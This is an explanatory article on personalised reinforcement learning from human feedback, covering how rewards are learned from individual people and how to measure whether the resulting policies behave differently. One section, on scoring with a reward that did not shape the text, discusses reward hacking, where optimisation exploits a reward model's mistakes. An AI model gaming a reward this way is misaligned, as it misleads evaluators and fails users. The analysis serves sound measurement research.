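# Do rewards learned from different people produce policies that behave differently?

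## How a reward is learned from one person and turned into a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers the way those people would. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The policy is the language model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Developers usually pool everyone's judgements to fit a single reward, called a global reward. Since about 2024, several research groups have instead fitted rewards to individual people and used these personal rewards to train or steer a model for each person.

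Suppose Ruth and Omar both ask an assistant how to get their landlord to repair a broken boiler, and both see the same two answers. Answer A is four lines long and curt. Answer B is longer and begins by sympathising about the cold. Ruth picks A and Omar picks B. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar case, in which some users want detail, others want concision, and a single reward fitted to both groups rates the two kinds of answer as equally likely to please. Fitting a separate reward to each person would avoid that. But a reward only scores answers, and Ruth and Omar see the text that a model writes. Whether a model fitted to Ruth's judgements would write differently from one fitted to Omar's depends on a fairly long series of steps between their choices and that text.

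### From comparisons to a reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is an early and clear example of this process, applied to summaries of Reddit posts. Human evaluators picked the better of two summaries, a reward model learned to predict the log odds of their pick, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. Developers train chat assistants in the same steps, starting with a model that has usually already learned to imitate answers written by people. They then collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field.

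To turn comparisons into scores, most of this work uses a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward. If the two scores are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either option. If a scores one point higher, the person picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88 per cent of the time. The reward model is normally a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a next word. Training adjusts its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

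Comparisons reveal only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score from Ruth's reward would not change the choices the formula predicts. So a higher score from Ruth's reward than from Omar's doesn't show that she is more satisfied than he is.

The formula also has only one r. If Ruth and Omar vote differently on the same pair, a global reward model cannot distinguish their votes from those of one person flipping a coin, unless some further input tells the two apart. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved that a global reward with unlimited flexibility reproduces the share of votes on each training pair, which they describe as majority voting. If seven in ten annotators choose A, the reward scores A higher for all ten. They also showed that the pooled estimate is further from the minority's true preference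 than from the majority's, and that this gap widens as the majority grows.

Many comparisons carry little or no information about the person who made them. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers from about twenty language models. One participant asked who the president of South Africa was. The first model answered "Jacob Zuma"; the second named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer, as nearly anyone would have. A reward model trained on this pair learns to score correct answers above outdated ones, but learns almost nothing about the participant.

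### From a reward to a policy

With a reward in hand, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − beta × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is a prompt and y a response that the policy generates. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model: for each response the policy produces, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, then average. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would hardly ever give. The number beta sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having this KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring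 answers. For personal rewards the penalty has a further consequence, since Ruth's policy and Omar's policy both pay for distance from the same starting model.

The long-standing method for this optimisation is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes small, capped changes to the policy that favour the high-scoring ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in that work. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average responses more likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO uses less memory than PPO because it doesn't need an extra network to estimate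 how well a response should score. DeepSeek first used GRPO for mathematics, but also used it for alignment with human preferences, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. When rewards are learned from individual people, dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in how strongly they feel, so if Omar feels exactly as Ruth does but ten times as strongly, their normalised scores are the same.

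Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model. The penalised objective has a known exact solution, and the authors use it to express the reward through the policy itself: up to a constant for each prompt, the reward of a response is beta times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the comparisons train the policy directly:

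loss = −log sigmoid(beta × log[policy(chosen) / start(chosen)] − beta × log[policy(rejected) / start(rejected)])

Two other methods leave the language model's parameters unchanged. Best-of-N draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The resulting policy stays close to the starting model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that its KL divergence from the starting model is at most log(N) − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for sixteen samples and 3.6 for a hundred. Ruth's reward can only select from answers that the starting model sometimes gives.

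Reward-guided decoding intervenes earlier, while the model is still producing the answer. In the version by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, the model proposes its k likeliest next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, and each candidate gets the score

model's own score for the token + w × r(text so far, plus the token)

The method picks the highest-scoring token or samples from the candidates, then repeats this for the next token. When w is zero, this is ordinary decoding. As Khanov and colleagues raised w, the average reward rose and then fell, and the text became less coherent at large weights, which limits how strongly a reward can steer the text. Another problem is that the reward model is trained on finished answers but has to score unfinished ones. *PAD* (2024) applies reward-guided decoding to personalisation by using the same features for everyone and changing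 only their weights from one person to the next.

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning for each user is computationally infeasible at scale, because each user would need separate trained parameters and each training run would have to be kept stable. They also rule out best-of-N as too slow for live use, which leaves reward-guided decoding with one shared model. Their argument is reasonable for deployment, but it matters little to a researcher who wants to know what two rewards do to a policy and can train a handful of policies.

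### Four ways to make the reward personal

The plainest option is a separate reward model for each person i:

r_i(x, y), with its own parameters for every i

With a separate reward model for each person, Ruth's reward need not resemble Omar's, but each model needs a lot of data. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) write that a reward model usually needs thousands of comparisons, whereas the PRISM participants in the training set of Rezk and colleagues supplied about 22 each. One of Rezk and colleagues' baselines is a smaller version of this approach, with one small neural network per user. Two separately trained models would also differ somewhat even if the same person had supplied both sets of comparisons, so a difference between Ruth's model and Omar's is weak evidence that their preferences differ.

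The other three options share most of the parameters across people and keep only a small part personal. In variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, the personal part is a vector z that nobody observes directly:

r(x, y, z), with z inferred from the person's own comparisons

A frozen language model first turns each pair the person judged into vectors. An encoder network combines these into a probability distribution over z, and the reward model scores a response using a sample from that distribution. The encoder and the reward model train together to predict the person's other choices well and to keep the distribution of z close to a common prior. At deployment, between two and eight answered questions would be enough to estimate z for a new user. However, the reward model can fail to use z, and Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning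 for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL may then revert to a single reward for everyone.

VPL also trains a single policy that takes z as an additional input. It is trained on many values of z drawn from the prior, and at deployment it receives the value inferred for the current user. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on vastly different scales, which made it hard to train one policy on all of them. They therefore replaced the raw score with the average probability that a response would win against a sample of alternatives, which always lies between 0 and 1. They trained such policies in simulated robot tasks, including one where a robot arm has to put a bowl where its owner wants it. Their language experiments tested the accuracy of the reward models using simulated users, with one type always choosing the more helpful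 answer and another the more honest one.

A third family treats a person's reward as a weighted sum of features that everybody shares. Personalization via Reward Factorization (PReF), the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, has the form

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

Each φ is a base reward function that a neural network learns from the whole population, and the λs are the person's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues first arrange the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and factorise it into user weights and features. They then refine both by maximum likelihood. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and estimate the weights by ordinary logistic regression on 10 to 20 answers. Each question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict from the answers so far. They also tested the method on real people.

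*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same form as PReF, but its weights must be non-negative and sum to one. This restricts which users it can represent. PReF can represent someone who dislikes a feature by giving it a negative weight, whereas LoRe can do so only if the population's data produced another feature that points the opposite way. In both methods, a new user whose taste lies outside the span of the learned features gets the nearest available approximation.

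The last family consists of conditional reward models, which take in a description of the person, or the person's history, as text. Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), by Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has the form

r(x, y | z), where z is now a written summary of the user

One language model generates a summary from the user's past conversations, and the reward model uses it to score responses. The two models train in alternation. The reward model learns to predict the user's choices from the current summaries. The summariser is trained with PPO, and its reward is the log-probability that the reward model assigns to the user's actual choice, so it learns to write summaries that help predict what the user picks. Users can also read and correct the summary, which they could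 not do with a vector.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) relies even more on text. The reward model receives the current question, a sample of the user's earlier choices and any criteria the user has stated. It generates a short persona suited to the situation, then a scoring rubric with weights, and finally a score for each candidate answer. The same user can thus get a rubric that favours brevity while driving and another that favours expressiveness in casual talk. To reduce noise, the method can average the scores from several rubrics generated for the user. It can also average scores inferred from the histories of similar users, and give the two averages equal weight in the final score. Half of Ruth's reward then comes from people who resemble her, which may well predict her choices better but also brings her reward closer to theirs.

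A policy can also be personalised without a reward model. Li and colleagues learn a vector for each user, which consists of a component shared by all users and a personal offset. They feed this vector into the language model with the prompt and train the whole system with a personalised form of DPO. For a new user, the model receives only the shared component.

### Ruth and Omar with numbers

For example, suppose the weighted sum has two features, brevity and warmth, whose weights sum to one as in LoRe. Ruth puts 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, while Omar puts 0.3 on brevity and 0.7 on warmth.

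| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Ruth's reward | Omar's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, curt) | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| B (long, kind) | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Ruth's reward scores answer A 2.0 points above answer B, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she will pick A 88 per cent of the time. Omar's reward scores A 0.5 points below B, so he will pick A 38 per cent of the time. If their judgements are pooled in equal numbers, A wins 63 per cent of the votes, and a global reward must score A 0.53 points above B to reproduce that share. Best-of-N on these two answers would choose A for Ruth and B for Omar under their personal rewards. Under the global reward it would choose A for both, so Omar would get the answer he likes less because Ruth's preference is stronger than his.

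A single comparison reveals little about a person's weights. A is three points ahead on brevity and two behind on warmth, so for a person who puts weight w on brevity and 1 − w on warmth, its lead is 3w − 2(1 − w), or 5w − 2. Anyone with w above 0.4 leans towards A. If a person chooses A, their w is probably above 0.4, but the choice does little to show whether it is closer to 0.45 or 0.95. To separate people with those two weights, the next question has to be a pair on which they would disagree, which is why questions are chosen adaptively. The problem is harder in real systems because they use more than two features, and the learned features don't have names like "brevity".

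### Where the difference can drop out

Rezk and colleagues argue that personalisation must cover the whole process from preference data to generated text, and that a method must specify how preferences become behaviour. Ruth and Omar's disagreement passes through five stages of that process and can shrink or disappear at any of them.

A difference between two people may not appear in their feedback if they judge too few pairs, or if all the pairs are like the Zuma-or-Ramaphosa one. Even if it does appear, the learned reward may not capture it, because the model may not use the personal variable or its features may have no direction that represents what the two people disagree about.

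Two accurate and clearly different rewards can have the same optimum. Suppose the example also has an answer C, as short as A and as kind as B, with 4 for brevity and 3 for warmth. C gets the top score from both Ruth's reward (3.8) and Omar's (3.3), so best-of-N selects C for both of them whenever it is among the candidates. Where the best answers differ, the KL penalty still limits how far each policy moves toward its own.

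Training then only approximates the optimum. It may stop before the two policies have separated, or the method may discard part of the information, as GRPO does with the strength of a preference. Training can also add differences unrelated to Ruth or Omar, because random seeds and the order of the data make any two runs differ.

The last step is sampling an answer from the policy. A policy assigns probabilities to possible answers, and a user sees only one sampled answer at a time. Suppose Ruth's policy gives curt answers 30 per cent of the time and Omar's gives them 20 per cent of the time. A few hundred samples from each policy would be enough to establish the difference, but when Ruth and Omar each ask about the boiler once, more often than not both will get the long answer.

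## What counts as a behavioural difference between two policies

The between-policy difference is the distance between the probabilities that Ruth's policy and Omar's give to the same responses, averaged over a set of prompts. Two policies can agree on arithmetic and differ widely on letters of condolence, so a figure for the difference means little without the prompts used to measure it.

Three other quantities often stand in for this one, and each can be large when the between-policy difference is zero.

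Two rewards can differ without producing policies that behave differently. Suppose Ruth hates answers in verse, Omar loves them, and they agree about everything else. Their rewards will differ sharply on any test set that contains poems. But if the starting model never answers questions about boilers in verse, best-of-N has no poem to choose or reject, and both rewards produce the same policy on those questions.

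Variation within a policy is separate from difference between policies. Suppose two policies, asked for a metaphor about time, both answer with a river half the time, a thief a quarter of the time and a candle a quarter of the time. The policies don't differ, because both give the same answers at the same rates. A person who sampled one answer from each would still see two different metaphors five times out of eight. In the opposite case, Ruth's policy always offers the river and Omar's always offers the thief. Neither policy's answers vary, yet the two policies differ as much as possible.

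*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 language models, measures how much one model repeats itself separately from how alike different models are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of that study's evidence but keep the two measurements separate, and one of their experiments shows why this is needed. They told fifteen models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery. Diversity within each model rose by 66 per cent, and diversity among the models' average answers by only 26 per cent, when measured by the number of independent dimensions along which the answers vary. But the models became no more different from one another when measured by the average dissimilarity of pairs.

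The last is better service to the user. If Ruth's policy writes "colour" and Omar's writes "color", anyone can tell the policies apart, but neither person may care. Answer C from the boiler example, which is short and kind, shows the reverse, because identical text serves both of them better. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalised dialogue, had an evaluator compare responses written with and without a user's profile. When the evaluator could not see the profile, it preferred the unpersonalised response 62.5 per cent of the time. When it could, the figure fell to 54.8 per cent, still a slight majority, and substituting a scrambled profile reversed more than half of that fall. The responses were the same throughout, so the evaluator's preference shifted by nearly eight points without any change in the text being judged.

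### Comparing the probabilities

The most direct measure is total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × sum over all responses y of |P(y) − Q(y)|

The total variation between two policies runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no responses in common. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies assign to any set of responses. If Ruth's policy is curt 30 per cent of the time, Omar's is curt 20 per cent of the time, and they differ in nothing else, the total variation is 0.10.

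KL divergence is another way to compare two people's policies. In the same example, it is 0.028 from Ruth's policy to Omar's and 0.026 in the other direction. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so it is at most 0.12 here.

A serious weakness of KL is that it can become infinite when one policy gives a response that the other never gives. If Ruth's policy produces a limerick once in a thousand answers and Omar's never does, the KL divergence from hers to his is infinite, although the limericks add at most 0.001 to the total variation. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, point out that ordinary settings cause this, such as letting one model choose among its 20 likeliest next tokens and the other among 30. Researchers have mostly used KL anyway because it is easy to compute,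 since the KL of a whole response is the sum of the expected KLs at each token. Total variation can't be split into a sum this way. But if both models' token probabilities are available, one can estimate it by drawing responses from Ruth's policy, dividing Omar's probability for each by Ruth's, and averaging 1 minus that ratio, counting negative values as zero.

Choosing between KL divergence and total variation can change a ranking. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of them and counted how often the most likely next token changed. That rate tracked total variation closely, with a median ratio of 1.05. When one compression method clearly changed more tokens than another, KL ranked it as closer to the original in 11 per cent of cases, and total variation did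 so in 1 per cent. The study didn't test personal policies, but its result is a good reason to prefer total variation for measuring how often behaviour changes.

Neither measure distinguishes a change of advice from a change of wording. Small differences at every token accumulate, so over several hundred tokens the total variation between two policies can approach 1 even if they recommend the same thing. One remedy is to sort the responses into groups, such as short and long, or warm and cold, and compare how likely each policy is to produce a response from each group. Grouping can lower the total variation but never raise it, and a researcher who picks the wrong groups will miss the difference.

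### Comparing the text

A blind test measures how well a reader or a classifier can tell which policy wrote a text. If the two policies are equally likely to have written it, the best possible judge is right with probability ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between them. If Ruth's policy is curt 30 per cent of the time and Omar's 20 per cent, the best judge guesses Ruth for a curt answer and Omar for any other, and is right 55 per cent of the time. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the same relation in a proof to limit how well anyone can tell two text distributions apart. A real classifier may do worse than the best possible judge, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the difference.

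Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers of this kind on about 10,000 texts from each model. Their classifier identified which of five commercial chatbots had written a text with 97.1 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 59.8 per cent for four sizes of a single model family, where guessing would give 25. For texts from one model under two sampling methods, its accuracy never exceeded 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

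Personal policies that share a starting model should be nearer to the harder end of that range. But a high score would not show that the difference matters, because a classifier can easily spot a policy that always opens with "Certainly!". Shuffling the words of each response barely reduced the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' classifiers, and the first token alone was enough for about 50 per cent accuracy on some groups of models.

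To compare texts more closely by meaning, researchers convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. They then compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings, where 1 means they point the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated prompts have a median similarity of about 0.11, which is not a fair baseline because almost any two answers to the same prompt look alike by comparison. Answers to one prompt that express clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still score 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8, the threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* had treated as a sign of convergence. So if Ruth's and Omar's answers have a similarity of 0.75, they may still express quite different ideas about the boiler.

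A better method compares how similar answers are across the two policies with how similar they are within each. Sun and colleagues did this with ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. Two answers from the same chatbot scored 0.66 on average, while answers from two different chatbots scored 0.50. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test by repeatedly shuffling answers between the two samples to see how large a gap arises by chance. If the test finds no difference, that is weak evidence that the two policies are the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the test on smaller models that had been swapped for copies stored at lower numerical precision. The test detected the swap less than 20 per cent of the time, and usually closer to 5 per cent. Running a model on different software could also lead to false results.

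A measure can also compare a policy's output with text that the person wrote. Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark from researchers' abstracts and the titles those researchers gave them. A policy writes a title for an abstract, and the score is that title's similarity to the real one in shared words, in the longest common sequence of words, or in meaning. The scoring uses no reward model, so a policy cannot score well by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. The measure suits tasks where the user could have done the writing, but it is a poor fit for the boiler question, because Ruth doesn't know the answer and what she would write herself may not be what she wants to read.

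### The cross-reward test

None of these measures connects a difference to what a particular person prefers. The cross-reward test does, by scoring every person's policy with every person's reward:

S(i, j) = average of r_j(x, y), where person i's policy writes y

*Habitats* (2026) uses the general form on a whole population of simulated agents, each trained on its own objective, and fills in a table with a row for every policy and a column for every reward. For Ruth and Omar, suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and come out like this:

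| Policy | Ruth's reward | Omar's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ruth's policy | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Omar's policy | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable, because the two rewards may not share a scale. Under Ruth's reward, her own policy gains 0.30 over the starting model. Omar's policy gains 0.26 under the same reward, even though its training did not use Ruth's judgements. That 0.26 comes from things both people like, perhaps correct facts and clear sentences. Only the remaining 0.04, or 13 per cent of her policy's gain, is specific to Ruth's preferences.

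If a developer reported only that the score of Ruth's policy rose from 0.50 to 0.80 under her reward, personalisation would seem to work very well. A stricter comparison would include a policy trained on the global reward. If that policy scored 0.79 under Ruth's reward, fitting a reward to her alone would have added 0.01.

The gap between two policies doesn't show whether training improved either one, which is why the table includes the starting model. If Ruth's policy scored 0.45 under her reward and Omar's scored 0.40, hers would be ahead by 0.05, but both would score below the starting model. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses an equivalent rule when choosing records from a user's history to put in a prompt. It credits a set of records as specific to the user only if the set also does better than no records.

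It also matters whose policy is used for comparison. If Ruth judged answers about housing law and Omar judged recipes, his policy might do badly under her reward because of the subject and not because of his taste. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be when a language model sorts news articles into categories with the help of a user's earlier articles. Accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when they replaced a user's history with a random user's, and by 3.6 points when they used a similar user's. It fell by only 0.9 points with an artificial history assembled from other people's articles, matched on category and chosen for similar text. Most of the apparent benefit of a user's own history therefore came from its topics. Their task was classification and not writing, but a cross-reward test can also mistake a difference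 in topic for a difference in taste. Comparing people who judged similar prompts avoids this problem.

The test can't detect a difference that neither reward measures, and two very different answers can receive the same score. Two policies can therefore have a personal gap of zero and still produce different text.

### The noise floor

Suppose a developer trains a second policy for Ruth from the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and it scores 0.77 under her reward instead of 0.80. The personal gain over Omar's policy falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The difference between two policies trained on one person's feedback, with different seeds or different splits of the data, is the noise floor, and a difference between two people's policies has to be compared with it.

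If a policy's score has a standard deviation of 0.03 across training runs, the difference between two separately trained policies has a standard deviation of about 0.042. Two policies trained for the same person would then differ by at least 0.04 about a third of the time. With nine runs each for Ruth and Omar, the standard error of the gap between their average scores falls to 0.014, and a gap of 0.04 would be hard to attribute to chance. Averaging over many pairs of people helps in the same way if the question is whether personal rewards matter in general, rather than whether Ruth's does.

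The floor applies to every measure, including total variation. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that the total variation between two trained models is at most the difference between the populations they learned from plus each model's learning error. When both datasets come from Ruth, the population difference is zero, but the models can still differ because of their learning errors.

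Measurement also adds noise. Price and colleagues compared a model with an independent copy of itself and got a distance above zero, because the software returned slightly different probabilities each time. As they averaged more repeated queries, this "self-noise floor" kept falling. The distance between two identical setups fell with it, whereas the distance between two different setups levelled off above it. Averaging more queries removes measurement noise but not the noise from training, which requires more training runs.

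Several experiments suggest that training noise alone can make policies behave noticeably differently. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training procedures on three language models with three seeds each, and reports that models trained on the same corpus could give different answers and earn different rewards. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also varied the seed, and measured cognitive biases. For some biases, one seed produced a model with almost no bias and another produced a model with a good deal of it, although averages over seeds were more stable. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), which trains a small set of policies to cover many preferences, notes that the seed can change the reward a policy reaches.

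Training a model twice with the same seed can give different results. Romanova and colleagues did this and got accuracies of 74.5 and 73.5 per cent, because the hardware's arithmetic was not fully repeatable. In their main experiment, a model trained with users' own histories beat one trained without any history by 2.3 points. One point of noise is large compared with that advantage, though the advantage appeared with all three seeds they tried.

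### Scoring with a reward that did not shape the text

Another problem with the 0.80 in the table is that Ruth's policy was scored with the same reward that shaped it. A learned reward contains mistakes, and training or guided decoding finds responses that score well because of them, which is known as reward hacking. Only Ruth's policy was optimized for her reward, so part of the 0.04 gap may come from mistakes in that reward rather than from her taste. Scoring a policy with its own reward can be very misleading. Rezk and colleagues found that some reward models scored the text they had guided above the starting model's text in nearly every comparison, even where similarity to the users' own writing had barely changed.

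*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which answers scored higher on the reward but did worse in a separate evaluation. The experiment used reward-guided decoding on the model Qwen3-8B and gradually increased the weight on the reward. The average reward rose, but at the higher weights GPT-4 rated the guided answers as good as or better than unguided ones less than 40 per cent of the time. Capping the reward tightly at each token prevented the decline. GPT-4's ratings are also a proxy for human judgement, but the decoding had not been optimised for them.

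A fairer grader for Ruth's policy would be Ruth herself, or a second reward fitted to comparisons of hers that the first reward never used. But people in PRISM supply about 22 comparisons each, so splitting them leaves only around eleven to fit each reward.

Wang and colleagues mainly study how to reshape a reward before using it. They treat alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Here, the provider picks a reward and the language model adapts to it. Their method pushes the scores of sufficiently good responses towards a maximum and the rest towards zero. To check that its benefits did not depend on one reward model, they guided text generation with one model and scored the results with another. The three reward models, UltraRM and two from the Skywork series, had learned from different sets of human preferences.

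They also measured how much these reward models disagree by having each one rank ten Qwen3 responses to each of 300 prompts, which gives 45 pairs per prompt. UltraRM and the Skywork model built on Qwen ordered 40.3 per cent of the pairs differently and ranked the same response first for 19.7 per cent of the prompts. UltraRM and the Skywork model built on Llama ordered 31.0 per cent of the pairs differently and ranked the same response first for 35.7 per cent of the prompts. Random rankings would differ on 50 per cent of the pairs and have the same top response for 10 per cent of the prompts, so UltraRM and the Qwen-based Skywork model are closer to chance than to full agreement.

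The scores under the second reward model were as follows. Controlled decoding, in the middle row, is a form of reward-guided decoding that trains a separate network to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer.

| Guiding reward | Scoring reward | Decoding method | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | ARGS | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| UltraRM | Skywork-Llama | Controlled decoding | −0.97 | −0.66 |
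| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM | ARGS | −4.58 | −4.52 |

Reshaping helped in all three rows, so the benefit was not confined to the reward that guided the text. The gain was only 0.06 in the last row, against 0.31 in the middle one, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because UltraRM disagrees more with Skywork-Qwen than with Skywork-Llama. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed by comparing the two gains, because they come from different scoring models with different scales and from different decoding methods.

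The table also cannot show whether a gain is shared or personal. It gives no score under the second reward for the starting model or for text guided by that reward, which were 0.50 and 0.80 in the invented example. Each reward model also pools the judgements of many people. The reward models may disagree because their annotators differed, but also because of differences in the underlying language model or in training. Only repeated fits to the same data would distinguish these causes.

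## Whether the learned reward keeps what is particular to the person

A reward fitted to Ruth's judgements can capture only what they show about her, and a single judgement is a noisy sign of taste. In the boiler example, under the Bradley-Terry formula, Ruth picks the curt answer 88 per cent of the time and Omar picks it 38 per cent of the time. If each votes once, their votes differ 59 per cent of the time. But if each votes twice on the same pair, Omar's two votes differ 47 per cent of the time and Ruth's differ 21 per cent. One vote from each therefore can't show whether their tastes differ or whether one of them was inconsistent.

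### Stable disagreement and inconsistency

Asking people the same question twice separates the two. If one person picks A with probability p, another picks it with probability q, and all the votes are independent, then

(how often the two people's votes differ) − (how often a person's own two votes differ, averaged over both people) = (p − q)²

For Ruth and Omar this is 59 − 34 = 25 per cent, the square of the 0.50 gap between their probabilities. It would be zero for two people with the same taste, even if both were very erratic.

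Preference datasets seldom record the same person judging the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called a response only "slightly better", their choices were so inconsistent that the study tested its models only on pairs rated "much better". *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified evaluators struggled to judge complex, high-quality answers consistently, and sometimes preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a problem for personalisation, because taste can affect the choice most when two answers are about equally good.

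Inconsistency also limits how much a personal reward can improve on a global one. On the boiler pair, a global reward does best by predicting A every time, which is right for 63 per cent of Ruth's and Omar's votes. Perfect personal rewards would predict A for Ruth and B for Omar, and would be right 75 per cent of the time. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a game in which the player may learn who the user is before picking an answer. Knowing the user never lowers the expected score, but here it adds only 12 points, and no reward can gain the remaining 25.

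Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call this gap the "room for personalization". They define it as the distance between the accuracy of a global reward and the consistency of individual users. (Strictly, a good reward can predict people better than they repeat themselves. Ruth and Omar repeat their choices 66 per cent of the time on average, nine points below the 75.) To see how the room varies, they compared eight methods on three datasets:

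| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | How often each user sides with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated personas with opposed tastes | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Five human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models acting as users | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

These columns all measure disagreement. Dong and colleagues also set out to characterise consistency, but they had no repeated judgements for TL;DR, and the simulated users in the other two datasets are perfectly consistent by construction. They estimate that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. If so, personalisation could gain only three to nine points over a reward that always matched the majority on TL;DR.

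Much of the disagreement on TL;DR could be noise. Suppose five people had identical tastes, all voted on every pair, and each voted against their own taste one time in ten. At least one of them would dissent on 41 per cent of pairs, not far below the 49 per cent in the table. But the vote would split three to two on only 8 per cent of pairs, compared with 27 per cent in the table. The remaining splits must come either from real differences in taste or from pairs that everybody finds hard, and distinguishing the two would require repeated votes from the same people.

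Personal rewards improved accuracy more where users disagreed more. The largest gains were on P-SOUPS, where the majority's preference predicts a user's choice only slightly better than chance. Dong and colleagues report differences of up to 36 per cent between methods when users strongly disagree. On TL;DR, nearly all the methods did equally well, including the global reward. The exception was a method that pasted a user's past choices into the prompt, which did worst on all three datasets. A small preliminary study by Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, also used TL;DR. It split 21 annotators into two groups and got accuracies of 53.2 and 52.7 per cent with separate rewards, against 52.1 with one reward, but these are all too close to chance to be strong evidence.

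The large gains come from simulated users, who cannot contradict themselves, while the only human annotators in the comparison showed almost no gain. This doesn't prove that people's tastes are alike, since summarising Reddit posts is a narrow task that may give people little to disagree about.

One simulated user in Personal-LLM sides with the majority only 33 per cent of the time. The global reward failed to capture this user's preferences, but a separate reward model for the user did capture them. A model with a learned vector for each user, as in Li and colleagues' method, had the best average accuracy but only partly captured this user's preferences.

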